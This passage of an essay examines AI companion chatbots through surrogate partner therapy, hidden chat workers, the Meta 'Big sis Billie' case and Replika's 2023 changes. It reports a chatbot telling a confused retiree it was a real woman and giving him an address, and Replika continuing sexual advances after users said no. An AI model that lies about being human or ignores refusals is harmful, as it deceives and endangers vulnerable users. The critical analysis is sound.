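If the two treatments were equally good, chance would put all four failures in the same group about one time in ten (P = 0.1), so the difference isn't statistically significant. The perfect score is also limited evidence, because a treatment that failed one woman in ten would still succeed with all 16 nearly a fifth of the time.

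The researchers did not assign the women at random, and the two groups started from different situations. Three of the couples separated during the therapy, a risk that the women with surrogates didn't face. Surrogates may have seemed more effective partly because a trained partner is easier to work with than a husband. The study also measured the outcome too early for a therapy meant to prepare people for later relationships. Intercourse at the end of treatment, presumably with the surrogate, doesn't show that a woman could later have a good sex life with a man she chose herself.

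A larger study, by Dauw in 1988, followed 489 heterosexual men with sexual dysfunctions, nearly all of whom had already tried conventional therapy without success. Three months after treatment, about 90% counted as successes. That is encouraging because these men had been hard to help, but Emelianchik-Key and Stickney mention no comparison group in their account of the study, and three months is a short time to find out whether someone can keep a relationship going.

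There are also detailed reports of single cases, including a man who began touching his sister and her friends after a brain injury in a car accident. Over 16 weeks with a surrogate, he learned about boundaries and how to satisfy most of his sexual needs alone, and his behavior improved greatly. A 2019 review of treatments for sexual side effects of antidepressants, *Management Strategies for Antidepressant-Related Sexual Dysfunction*, found minimal data on surrogate therapy and no published controlled trials. In *Surrogate partner therapy* (2014), Aloni herself, writing with Rosenbaum and Heruti, concedes the lack of published evidence and urges clinics that use surrogates to collect and publish their results.

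Emelianchik-Key and Stickney say that no data show surrogate therapy ever harming a client, but this is weak reassurance because there is so little research. The therapy probably helps some people who have no partner to practice with, though nobody seems to know how their lives go afterward.

### Attachment and other objections

Clients may come to expect the surrogate's patience from later partners, who have needs and bad days of their own. They may also fall in love with the surrogate. Dor says there are always cases of falling in love, usually on the client's side. Sometimes it happens to surrogates too. Sarah, who also worked at Aloni's clinic, let her last meeting with one man run to three hours because she could not bear to end it. There were "a lot of tears and pain", but she didn't take his phone number.

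Practitioners reply that attachment is part of the treatment. IPSA's *What is Surrogate Partner Therapy?* describes the relationship as a model of every stage of a real one, including quarrels and the ending. A person who has never been close to anyone has also never had a breakup, and can go through this one with a therapist's help. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes mainly from people who practice the therapy. Oreg and her colleagues interviewed 12 surrogates and Aloni, all from one clinic, and did not ask any clients how the endings felt.

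The late sex therapist David Schnarch argued that most of his colleagues could treat sexual problems without surrogates and avoid both the emotional risks and the lawsuits. Supporters answer that talk and homework have limited use when the client has no partner to practice with. Other critics worry that surrogates are not trained to recognize a psychological crisis. Practitioners rely on the therapist to notice one, which is another reason for the report after each session.

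Freckelton, in *Sexual Surrogate Partner Therapy*, finds it ethically difficult for a registered health practitioner to arrange sexual contact for a patient at all. IPSA's *Legal and Ethical Status* describes the legal position of surrogates as undefined in most of the United States and most other countries. In 1997 Kamala Harris, then a deputy district attorney in California, told a newspaper that the practice was not illegal between consenting adults on a licensed therapist's referral. That was one prosecutor's opinion, though IPSA had faced no lawsuit by 2021. France treats surrogates as sex workers, whose clients risk a fine of up to €3,750. In 2013 its national ethics committee advised against legalizing sexual surrogacy.

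### A companion designed to be needed less

Suppose a recently divorced man wants to date again but panics at the thought, and he signs up for a companion app modeled on surrogate partner therapy. The app would first have him state a goal, such as going on three dates without canceling. The companion could then rehearse with him in increasingly difficult steps, from small talk to asking for a kiss, and each step would end with something to try with a real person.

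A chatbot can't provide touch, which takes up much of a surrogate's time, so it could not replace the treatment for vaginismus. It could let a user practice conversation, hearing no, and saying goodbye. To prepare the user well for a human partner, it would sometimes have to misunderstand, disagree or get tired, even though this would make it less pleasant. Dor faced a similar choice when he wondered whether to take Viagra before a session. Taking it would let his client practice penetration as planned, but if he didn't, she might learn to cope with a partner who couldn't get an erection, as she might well have to do one day.

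*An outside check* would mean that someone other than the companion monitors how he is doing. A human therapist could do this, or perhaps a separate AI system that asks him every few weeks about his dates, sleep and friends. The check isn't independent if the company selling the companion also runs the checker and earns more when he stays. Even a human therapist usually earns more from a longer treatment, but a therapist can at least lose a license. The man would also need to know who can see which information about him. IPSA's code restricts client information to the three people involved, except with the client's permission, in disguised form, or in cases of clear danger.

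*A planned reduction in use* could begin once he is dating. Sessions with the companion might drop from five evenings a week to three, then one, and end with a goodbye scene he has known about since the start. An assistant without a romantic persona could remain available afterward, as the therapist does.

Training such a companion simply to reduce use would be a mistake. If a reply scored well when the user stopped answering, the reverse of Chai's method, training would reward replies so dull or unkind that people left. Suppose two users both drop from 90 minutes a day to 10, one after finding a girlfriend and the other after moving to a more flattering app. The company can't tell them apart by their minutes, so it has to measure progress toward the goal and check again some months later. It would also need a different pricing model, such as a fixed fee for a whole course, because a monthly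 subscription loses money whenever a user succeeds.

### Most users are not patients

Surrogate therapy is a limited model for AI companions because surrogates work with people who have asked for help. IPSA-certified surrogates turn away anyone who isn't already in therapy for the problem. Someone who spends half an hour before bed on a romance with a vampire may have no problem to solve and enjoy it much as other people enjoy novels. An 85-year-old widow may want company in the evenings but have no wish to date. Giving either of them a treatment plan in an app would imply that something is wrong with their lives.

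Some people who pay for real sex want the service without the therapy. In *The sex surrogacy dilemma*, the journalist Astrid Landon describes Patricia Assouline, a French actor who cannot use her arms or legs and who first had sex in her forties, with a paid surrogate. In France this kind of "sexual assistance" involves no therapist and no planned ending. Landon reports that Assouline was euphoric and has met surrogates regularly ever since. By the standards of surrogate partner therapy she has never finished, but it is hard to see why she should have to if the meetings make her life better and she can stop when she likes.

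A company also couldn't secretly wean users off a companion and claim to follow the surrogate model, because the code requires the client to know the aims and limits from the start. This suggests making the planned ending optional. But the people who would benefit most from it may be the least likely to choose it, particularly late at night in the middle of a conversation. So a company could ask at sign-up, and again a few months later, whether the user wants the companion to matter less to them over time.

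## Hidden chat workers and a bot that said it was real

A surrogate's client knows who is in the room and who will hear about the session afterward, but a company that sells intimate conversation by text can hide both from its customers. Some customers write to a woman who doesn't exist, and others write to a real woman but get replies from a stranger. In March 2025 a chatbot told a man it was real when he asked.

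### A chat worker in Nairobi

Michael Geoffrey Asia trained as an air cargo agent in Kenya, could not find work in aviation, and took a job labeling data for AI systems. It paid too little to support his family, so he also became a "text chat operator" for New Media Services. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Asia (2025) describes logging in to find three to five invented people to play at once. On one day they might include Jessica, a 24-year-old lesbian student from California, and Joe, a 30-year-old gay man from Florida. Several operators shared each profile across shifts, so he often took over a days-old romance and had to read the chat to learn what the character had already told the customer. Sometimes nobody had told him the character's sex, and he had to work it out from the old messages.

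The company paid him $0.05 for each message that reached a minimum length, and a dashboard counted the messages as he typed. It also measured how fast he replied, how engaged customers stayed and how smoothly he kept up each character. Workers who fell behind could get fewer chats or lose the job. He had to ask customers personal questions, remember the answers and make them feel desired, but he couldn't tell them anything true about himself. Customers told him about their divorces and their fear of dying alone. He answered with what he calls scripted empathy and told them he loved them, while his wife and children slept three meters away. His family thought he was doing technical support, and a non-disclosure agreement kept him from correcting them.

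Unlike the escorts in Bernstein's or Abel's studies, Asia set no limits of his own and could not refuse or skip a conversation. When a man asked one of his female characters for sex, Asia, who is straight, felt revulsion and had to answer as a willing woman. Playing a part protected Berg's performers but not Asia, whose whole job was playing parts, perhaps because he couldn't turn any of them down or talk about them at home. He also served in his church and believed that he was cheating lonely people. He lost sleep, withdrew from his family and found it hard to tell his wife he loved her. Once, when the platform ran a check meant only to establish that he was human and not a bot, he panicked and argued that he was a real woman, giving details about "her" periods.

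This is one person's testimony. He also interviewed seven colleagues, one of whom said a partner had left because of the damage the work did, but the accounts of eight people who know each other can't show how common such harm is. Other reporting supports his general description of the trade. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023), working with VICE World News, put a reporter undercover on Texting Factory, another platform where Asia says he worked. The reporter was a 37-year-old man in London, and his first task was to write as "Julie", who was 26 and looking for a fling.

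Asia suspects that he was also training an AI to replace him. The platform recorded every message he sent and tracked which words kept customers engaged, and Chai trained its reward model on similar data. But he has no contract or company statement showing that anyone used his chats this way. In his preface, he presents training AI companions as part of his job, while in later chapters he writes of what the company was "probably" doing. Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *Report Reveals the Devastating Cost of AI Intimacy*, call this use of his chats likely. A company with such records would have had an obvious use for them, but the evidence shows only that this was possible.

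Customers sometimes asked him whether he was real or tested whether he was a bot, and he began to wonder whether they thought they had bought an AI girlfriend. If so, he was a man imitating a machine that was imitating a woman. The company never told him what the customers believed.

### OnlyFans and its chatters

On OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for sexual material, the woman in the pictures is usually a real person. Fans who subscribe to her account can message her, and in those messages they tip her and buy more explicit videos. One creator, Alanya, was hearing from up to 70 people a day when she signed up with an agency that offered to answer for her, according to the newspaper feature *Sex workers, ‘chatters’ and the dark art of deception on OnlyFans*. Agencies hire "chatters" in several time zones to answer messages so that an account can earn money around the clock. One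 agency's work manual ran to 77 pages.

A man in the business, speaking from Pakistan, told Vice that chatters work eight-hour shifts and handle the inboxes of three or four creators at a time. He thought fans didn't much mind if the tone of voice changed. But *AI is coming for the OnlyFans chat industry* (Sternlicht, 2024) reports that creators and managers feared fans would break off a lucrative relationship if they sensed a substitute. A woman in the Philippines told the BBC that she earned under $2 an hour for impersonating much better paid models, and *‘Icky and heartbreaking’* (Vallance) reports that a union for chatters is worried about how little regulation the work has.

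How much a fan loses depends on what he wanted. If he wanted an arousing exchange with somebody, a competent chatter may have given him one. But a fan who pays to write to a particular woman is trying to buy intimacy in Jones and Hannem's sense, which is privileged access to her. A chatter can't supply that, however warm the messages are. Two former subscribers in Illinois said they would have paid less or not subscribed if they had known that chatters might be writing the replies, according to Court Watch's *OnlyFans sued after two guys realized they might not actually be talking*.

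The two men sued, but so far such suits have mostly failed. In September 2025 a federal judge held that the Illinois subscribers must sue in England because the site's terms of service require it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds* (2025). A second group sued in California in July 2024, naming both Fenix, the company that runs OnlyFans, and several agencies. They allege that agencies give chatters telemarketing-style scripts written to get as much money as possible out of each fan, and that special software lets a whole team run one woman's account. A judge dismissed that case in December 2025 but let the subscribers revise it, according to Goldman's *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*.

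The court ruled on the revised version on May 19, 2026. It permanently dismissed the racketeering and fraud claims and most of the contract claims, according to internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* (2026). The subscribers may try again with two contract theories against OnlyFans and an unfair competition claim against the agencies. One privacy claim against the agencies can go ahead without changes.

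OnlyFans won because of its terms of service and its disclosures, not because its promises were true. American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but the judge held that this protection doesn't cover the company's own statements about direct and authentic contact with creators. The subscribers still had trouble turning those statements into a contract. Tushnet (2026), in *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans*, explains that the words "Direct message with this user" appeared in the offer to subscribe and not in the terms of service, which are written to be the entire agreement. The court thus gave more weight to terms that few fans will have read than to the offer they clicked on. On fraud, the court noted that OnlyFans had disclosed the use of third parties.

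The privacy claim relies on the Video Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1988 to keep video rental records confidential. The subscribers say they gave their full names and photographs of their faces to someone they thought was the creator. They allege that the agencies let chatters see this information and a record of the videos each man had requested. Nobody has proved any of this yet, since the ruling decides only which claims may continue. OnlyFans told the BBC that it has no connection with management agencies and does not endorse them, according to TV Guide's *BBC’s OnlyFans* (2026).

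Some agencies have begun to replace the chatters with software. *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don't have to* (2024), a July Reuters report carried by The Star, found agencies that used AI to exchange sexual messages with subscribers without telling them. One agency boasted that its chatbot, FlirtFlow, "creates authentic connections". Another tool, ChatPersona, which had about 6,000 customers when Dataconomy wrote about it, drafts messages, but a person has to send each one. Its founder says it therefore complies with OnlyFans' terms. OnlyFans had earlier prohibited AI chatbots, though its terms at that point didn't explicitly mention AI chatters. With a tool like this, a fan who asks whether he is talking to a human can get a technically true yes, even though a model wrote the messages and the woman whose name is on them may never see them.

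Sternlicht suggests that it may not be bad for machines to take over such grueling work. Asia partly agreed. He found the job filthy and suffocating, but the thought of a machine replacing him was no comfort, because it meant he was disposable as well as exploited. Automation doesn't help the fan, who was already wrong about which person was writing to him and is now also wrong about whether it is a person.

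### "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. A stroke in 2017 had left him unable to work. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, had recently got lost in his neighborhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. Outside his family, he socialized mainly on Facebook, where he came across Big sis Billie, a chatbot persona made by Meta. Meta had adapted it from an earlier persona with Kendall Jenner's face. It introduced itself to users as an older sister and confidante.

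*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), reconstructs the conversation from a transcript that Bue's family supplied. Bue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. The bot began to flirt. He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused, and that he liked it, but he never asked for romance. When it said its feelings went beyond sisterly love, he suggested they wait and meet first. The bot offered to visit him that weekend. He said he would rather visit it, and asked several times whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

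On March 25 he packed a suitcase. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, his wife hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him. He fell near a parking lot while hurrying to the train in the dark, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

Bue was on that road only because he believed a woman was waiting for him, and the transcript shows that he got this belief from the bot. A fall can happen on any trip, and many people would have laughed at an apartment numbered 404, the error code for a missing web page. But his daughter Julie thought he would probably have stayed home if the bot hadn't claimed to be real, which seems right, since he kept asking whether it was. She didn't object to the bot telling him pleasant things, but she asked why it had to lie.

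The chat had a disclaimer at the top that its messages were generated by AI, but the bot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name, but next to the profile picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. A confused man could easily take the check mark as confirmation that Billie was real.

Meta's rules did not restrict its chatbots from telling users that they were real people or from proposing to meet them. The rules were set out for staff and contractors in an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It permitted romantic role-play with adults and, until Reuters asked about it, "romantic or sensual" conversation with children. It also didn't require bots to give accurate information. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages on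 romance with children, which it called erroneous, and said it was revising the rest. As of August 2025 it had not changed the provisions that let bots give false information or engage in romantic role-play with adults. It declined to comment on Bue's death or on why its bots are allowed to claim to be people. Four months after he died, Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter, including at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

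Meta probably never told Billie to lie about being human. A model playing a flirtatious woman continues the scene in whatever way fits best, and in most love stories a woman who is asked whether she is real says yes. Someone has to train or instruct the model to break character to prevent that answer. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected an emphasis on engagement, and two people said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

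### Four things a user can be wrong about

Users can learn from an "AI" label only whether a companion is a machine. They can still be mistaken about who reads the conversation, whether the companion feels anything for them, and whether its affection is a way of selling to them.

The label can even make people more mistaken about who is reading. A woman who thinks only software will see her messages may confide things she would never write to a stranger. If Asia's odder suspicion is correct, some customers of supposed AI companions were doing that while a man in Nairobi read their messages. A company can also employ people to check conversations for safety or to label them for training. Such a user needs a plain list of who can open her messages before she starts confiding. A surrogate's client gets something close to this from the rule that his information stays among three people.

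Feelings are harder to disclose. When Asia wrote that he wanted a man, he felt disgust, and anyone could have learned this by asking him after work. Asking a language model whether it feels anything cannot yet settle the question. Some users will take "AI" to mean that it certainly feels nothing, while others will decide that it loves them in its own way. The company should not pretend to know more than it does, but it does know that it wrote the character, that it trained the model to sound affectionate, and that Billie had no face and could not blush.

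A user can get all of this right and still not realize that the affection is meant to sell him something. An OnlyFans fan may really be writing to the woman he subscribed to, while her compliments follow a script for selling videos. A user of a clearly labeled chatbot may not know that the app sends him tender replies because they keep people typing. Alison Lee, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told Reuters that the best way to sustain use is to prey on people's "deepest desires to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed". An escort's client and a subscriber both know the price, but the subscriber can't tell whether "I missed you" is part of the service he has bought or an advertisement for the next one.

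These mistakes matter for the choice of alignment target because measures of satisfaction and engagement don't reveal them. Asia's customers kept paying. Bue kept answering, so a reward model like Chai's would have scored "I'm REAL" as a good reply. Considered preference is a better target because it requires informed reflection, and a man who thinks a chatbot is a woman in Manhattan is not informed. The lie would usually be bad for welfare too, but a lonely person might be happier for the rest of his life if he never found out. Anyone who thinks he was still wronged values honesty for more than its effects on welfare.

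### Do reminders help?

Telling people that they are talking to a machine changes what they do. In *Machines vs. Humans*, published in 2019, the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient human workers. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers evidently wanted this information, and the seller had a strong reason to withhold it.

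Sympathetic replies also comfort people less when they know an AI wrote them. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply. AI had written the replies, but participants found them more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when the researchers attributed them to a human. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, until they learned where the replies came from.

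An earlier experiment, however, suggests that the benefit of confiding in someone may not depend on a false belief about who they are. For *Psychological, relational, and emotional effects of self-disclosure after conversations with a chatbot* (2018), Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner asked 98 people to talk about themselves online with a partner they believed was either a person or a chatbot. A person wrote the partner's messages in both cases. Participants benefited as much from opening up about their feelings when they thought they were talking to a chatbot as when they thought they were talking to a person. The sample was small, and an hour with a stranger is weak evidence about a companion someone has had for two years.

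None of these experiments tested repeated reminders to people who already know they are talking to a chatbot. Some laws now require such reminders. New York's requires one at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, object in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026). They argue that most people who seek out a companion chatbot know what it is and become attached anyway, so a reminder adds no information. Some confide in it because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip. A reminder may make isolated users lonelier by stressing that the only one who seems to care about them is not human. They also fear that a few users who grieve that their companion exists in a different reality may come to think of suicide as a way to join it. They want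 research on when to send reminders and when to withhold them.

The studies by Rubin and by Yin support one step of this argument, since an AI label took away some of the comfort. They don't show that the label leaves anyone worse off than before, let alone in danger, and their participants were not isolated people in love with a chatbot. Finding out would take a randomized trial. Researchers could assign existing companion users to receive no reminders, reminders at fixed intervals, or reminders that avoid moments of distress, and then track their loneliness, use and suicidal thoughts for some months. They would have to report isolated users separately, because an average could hide harm to a small group. Reminders might also have benefits that the objection leaves out, such as interrupting a long session and letting the user notice how late it is. A trial could test for this by giving another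 group a message that mentions only the time.

Bue's case shows the harm of a false answer to a direct question. It doesn't tell us much about timed reminders. His exchange with Billie was about a thousand words long, so it could easily have ended before a three-hour reminder appeared, though the notice at the start did scroll out of view. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about telling people, unprompted, what they already know. But a person who sincerely asks whether the companion is real may not know, so some developers' written rules forbid a model to deny being an AI in that situation.

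"Are you real?" can be a sincere question or a line in a love scene. When a companion can't tell which, it could leave the character for one sentence to say that it is an AI and that nobody is waiting at any address, then ask whether the user wants to go on with the story. A user who was only playing loses a moment of immersion and can say yes.

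## Replika: unwanted sexual advances and the removal of erotic role-play

Big sis Billie flirted with a man who had never asked for romance. Users of Replika, a chatbot owned by the San Francisco company Luka, had complained of similar behavior for years. Many told the chatbot to stop, but it continued. In February 2023, Luka removed sexual role-play overnight for everyone, including people who had paid for it and thought of their companion as a spouse.

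### How Replika sold romance

Luka marketed Replika as "the AI companion who cares", and app stores listed it under health and fitness. Basic conversation was free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a subscription cost $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could make the companion a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and the app invited those who chose a spouse to "exchange vows and roleplay married life". The subscription also unlocked erotic role-play. About half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

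Luka also used sex to find new subscribers. According to *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025), female avatars began sending erotic selfies in September 2022, and male avatars followed in December. Some users received a blurred picture of their companion in underwear with an offer to subscribe. At the seventh message, one user's companion said it "missed" them and offered lingerie pictures.

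Replika's underlying model had also changed, from OpenAI's GPT-3, which it used for some months from June 2020, to a version of the older GPT-2 that Luka had trained further on users' feedback and was using by August 2021. Namvarpour and colleagues think this less constrained model may have made unwanted advances more common. They cite research finding that Replika's users were mostly young men, and that young men are more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. A model trained on everyone's pooled feedback can learn to flirt because users usually like it, and then flirt with someone who came for help with anxiety.

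### What happened when users said no

Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the American Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and used software to pick out 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about unwanted sexual behavior. The researchers read those and rejected 240 as false alarms. They sorted the remaining 800 by what had happened, and a review could fall into more than one category.

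| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment without enough detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |
| Sexual behavior that continued despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Flirting that led to a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety settings or commands that did not work | 85 | 10.6% |
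| Sexual behavior very early in the relationship | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |

Reviewers had tried saying "no" and "stop" and voting down the replies they disliked. When one told the companion about a real-life partner, it said it would tie the user up. Another had chosen the brother setting to prevent advances but still got them. Some people who had paid for the romantic setting also complained, including one whose companion assaulted them in role-play, so choosing a romantic partner evidently didn't mean agreeing to everything the partner might do.

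*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) classifies harmful things that Replika said to users and puts 16.3% of them under sexual misconduct. In one case the companion kept making advances after the user had plainly said they weren't interested in sex with it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studies Reddit posts about companion chatbots generally that a classifier judged likely to come from teenagers. These posts also describe unwanted shifts into romantic or sexual roles. The paper cites earlier work in which sexual conversations continued after a user said they were a minor.

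We can't tell from these reviews how often Replika ignored a refusal. The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews, and even in the worst month, December 2022, such complaints were just under 3% of reviews. People whose companion stopped when asked had no reason to complain, and some whose companion didn't stop probably deleted the app without writing a review. The count may also be too low because the researchers checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 flagged, not the tens of thousands of others. They had no access to the chats. Still, 177 reviewers described much the same failure, so it can't have been an isolated incident.

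Namvarpour and colleagues attribute such harassment to flawed training data and design rather than to any intent to harass. That is plausible for the ignored refusals, since a model generating a love scene may continue as if "no" were part of the scene. It is much less plausible for the blurred pictures, because someone had to design the blur and set the price. Reviews also suggest that the app used a simple keyword filter to reserve sexual topics for paying customers. One reviewer ran into the paywall when trying to talk about a somewhat sexual problem. A filter like that could presumably also have detected users saying "stop".

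### February 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Luka had 20 days to meet the regulator's requirements or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country.

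Luka removed erotic role-play without warning its users. Companions that had answered sexual messages in kind now replied, "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last, and many described it on Reddit and Discord as rejection or heartbreak. The moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

Complaints of harassment in Play Store reviews fell considerably after Luka removed erotic role-play. The removal fixed a real problem for users who wanted a friend but created another for users who wanted a lover. A company that watches only its average rating can miss both effects, because the two groups' ratings partly cancel out.

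On March 24 Luka let users who had signed up before February 1 return to the old version of their companion. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". People who joined later did not get this option. That seems a reasonable cutoff, because most of them had no sexual relationship with a Replika to lose.

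### Losing a partner who still answers

The companions kept answering throughout those seven weeks. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of changes and shutdowns on several platforms, distinguishes technical continuity (the service is still available) from relational continuity (users can carry on with the same companion in the ways that sustained the relationship). Users' posts showed larger increases in loneliness, depression and suicidal expression where relational continuity broke down more completely.

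De Freitas and colleagues call what happened at Replika "identity discontinuity", meaning that the user comes to feel the companion is no longer the same individual. The idea comes from philosophy and from psychological research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person. Changes in morality or personality affect these judgments more than memory loss does, including when people judge a relative with a brain disease. On this view, a Replika that has turned cold will seem like a different individual even if it still remembers the user's birthday.

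The paper's first two studies measured how attached users were to Replika. In one, 101 people from Replika forums rated their companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only a close family member. In the other, 120 users imagined that Replika and other things they were fond of no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, the mourning they expected to feel averaged 64 for Replika, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. These users expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favorite app or car as to lose Replika, but to mourn Replika more. Both samples came from fan communities, so they probably overstate how attached a typical user is.

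The third study used the removal as a natural experiment. The researchers gathered 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the change to 141 per day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%), and posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. The share of negative posts did not rise comparably in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. Of 100 posts that software classified as sad, 40 linked the sadness to a total loss of the companion.

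The researchers have since published a larger version of this work, which also covers ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites its finding that the share of negative posts in the Replika forum rose from 13% to 38%. In the 2024 version, the share before the change was about a quarter, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Unhappy users also had more reason to post than contented ones.

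Two experiments then tested whether a change of identity causes mourning. In the first, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and rejecting. Some also read that the company would let them go back to the original. Without that option, the average mourning score was 8 for an unchanged companion and 51 for a cold one. The option lowered the score for a cold companion to 39, removing a little over a quarter of the increase. It raised the score for an unchanged companion to 16, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

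The second experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that made the companion more capable. Mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed and 21 when the companion understood language better. It rose to 40 when the companion could talk with more than 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this last version was technically an improvement.

These experiments show that a change in how the companion treats the user can cause people to expect grief. But the participants were imagining an update, and wording such as "your AI companion rejects your attempts to hang out" partly suggests how to feel. The evidence from users who experienced the real removal is correlational. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey from the same project, taken soon after the removal, in which users who saw more change in their companion's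 identity reported more mourning and worse mental health. Distress might also make people more likely to say that their companion is gone. None of these studies followed the same users for months, so we don't know how many recovered quickly or were eventually glad of the break.

### The Italian fine

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in a decision dated April 10, 2025. It found that until February 2, 2023, Luka had identified no legal basis for processing users' data and had no age check, although it said that minors were excluded (datepersonale.md, *administrative fine of 5 million euros*). The newer age check still had several deficiencies. The regulator also opened a second investigation, into how Luka trains its model. A court challenge to the decision is pending, according to the authority's press release (Garante privacy, *AI*). Boles wrote in September 2026 that the app was still banned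 in Italy, though the European Data Protection Board's notice of the 2025 decision lists only a fine and an order to comply (EDPB, *AI*).

The findings concern data and children, not whether a company may sell someone a companion as a spouse for life and then change her overnight. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* argues that few legal rules apply to a companion like Replika as long as the company discloses that it is artificial and it performs as promoted. After February 2023 Replika arguably did not perform as promoted, which would give a subscriber grounds to ask for a refund, though it would be harder to claim compensation for grief.

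### What a fair change would need

Escorts can state their limits before a client books, and a surrogate's client has a therapist to explain a refusal. Replika's users had neither protection. The companion first made sexual advances that violated users' own limits, and Luka then removed erotic role-play without warning from people who had paid for it. Users encountered the new limit as a line of dialogue, "Let's change the subject," which reads like a lover's sudden refusal even though Luka had made the decision.

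A fairer version would start with a message from the company, outside the character, explaining who made the decision and why, whether it is permanent, and what will stay the same. The message would cost the company almost nothing and might reduce the sense of rejection, which researchers could test by adding such a message to the cold-companion experiment.

The Italian order covered Italians' data, so Luka could have suspended the service in Italy and given everyone else some weeks' notice before removing erotic role-play. Luka could reply that minors in other countries were using the app too, and that each extra week would have exposed them to sexual content. That is a good reason to switch the feature off for anyone whose age Luka hadn't checked, but a weaker reason to switch it off without notice for adults who were willing to prove their age.

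Users also need *a way to keep the relationship or end it*. Some will want the old version back, as Luka eventually allowed, and others will want a copy of their conversations and a last evening with their companion. Customers who paid in advance should get a refund for what they can no longer use, particularly if they bought a lifetime subscription, which costs as much as 15 monthly payments. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how such relationships end. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, the paper recommends advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and readable chat records.

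Users may still grieve when they are warned that their companions will be removed. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026), a Chinese news feature, describes how at least two large platforms removed user-made companions on July 15, 2026, the day new national rules took effect. Users had about twelve days' notice, and one platform let them move selected chats to a separate app. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, knew the date but had been too busy to think about it. On the last evening, she and her companion agreed on beef stew for dinner. She asked him to wait for her to come home, and the app replied that he had been deleted. A month later, she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and didn't notice. Other users spent the notice period saving years of conversation or trying to rebuild their partners on their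 own computers, which Replika's users had no chance to do before the change.

A company can also plan for this in advance. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a "relational impact assessment" before launch and argues that one would have revealed Replika's problems at the design stage. This is easy to say in hindsight, but a company about to sell lifetime subscriptions to an AI spouse could at least consider what it will do if a regulator objects to the sexual content.

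### If the old behavior was harmful

It makes sense to give users notice before removing something they have agreed to and come to rely on, but they don't need three weeks' warning that a chatbot will stop harassing them. Luka should have ended the unrequested advances, the blurred pictures and any sexual talk with minors as soon as it knew of them. It could have done so without removing role-play between a consenting adult and a companion set to "spouse".

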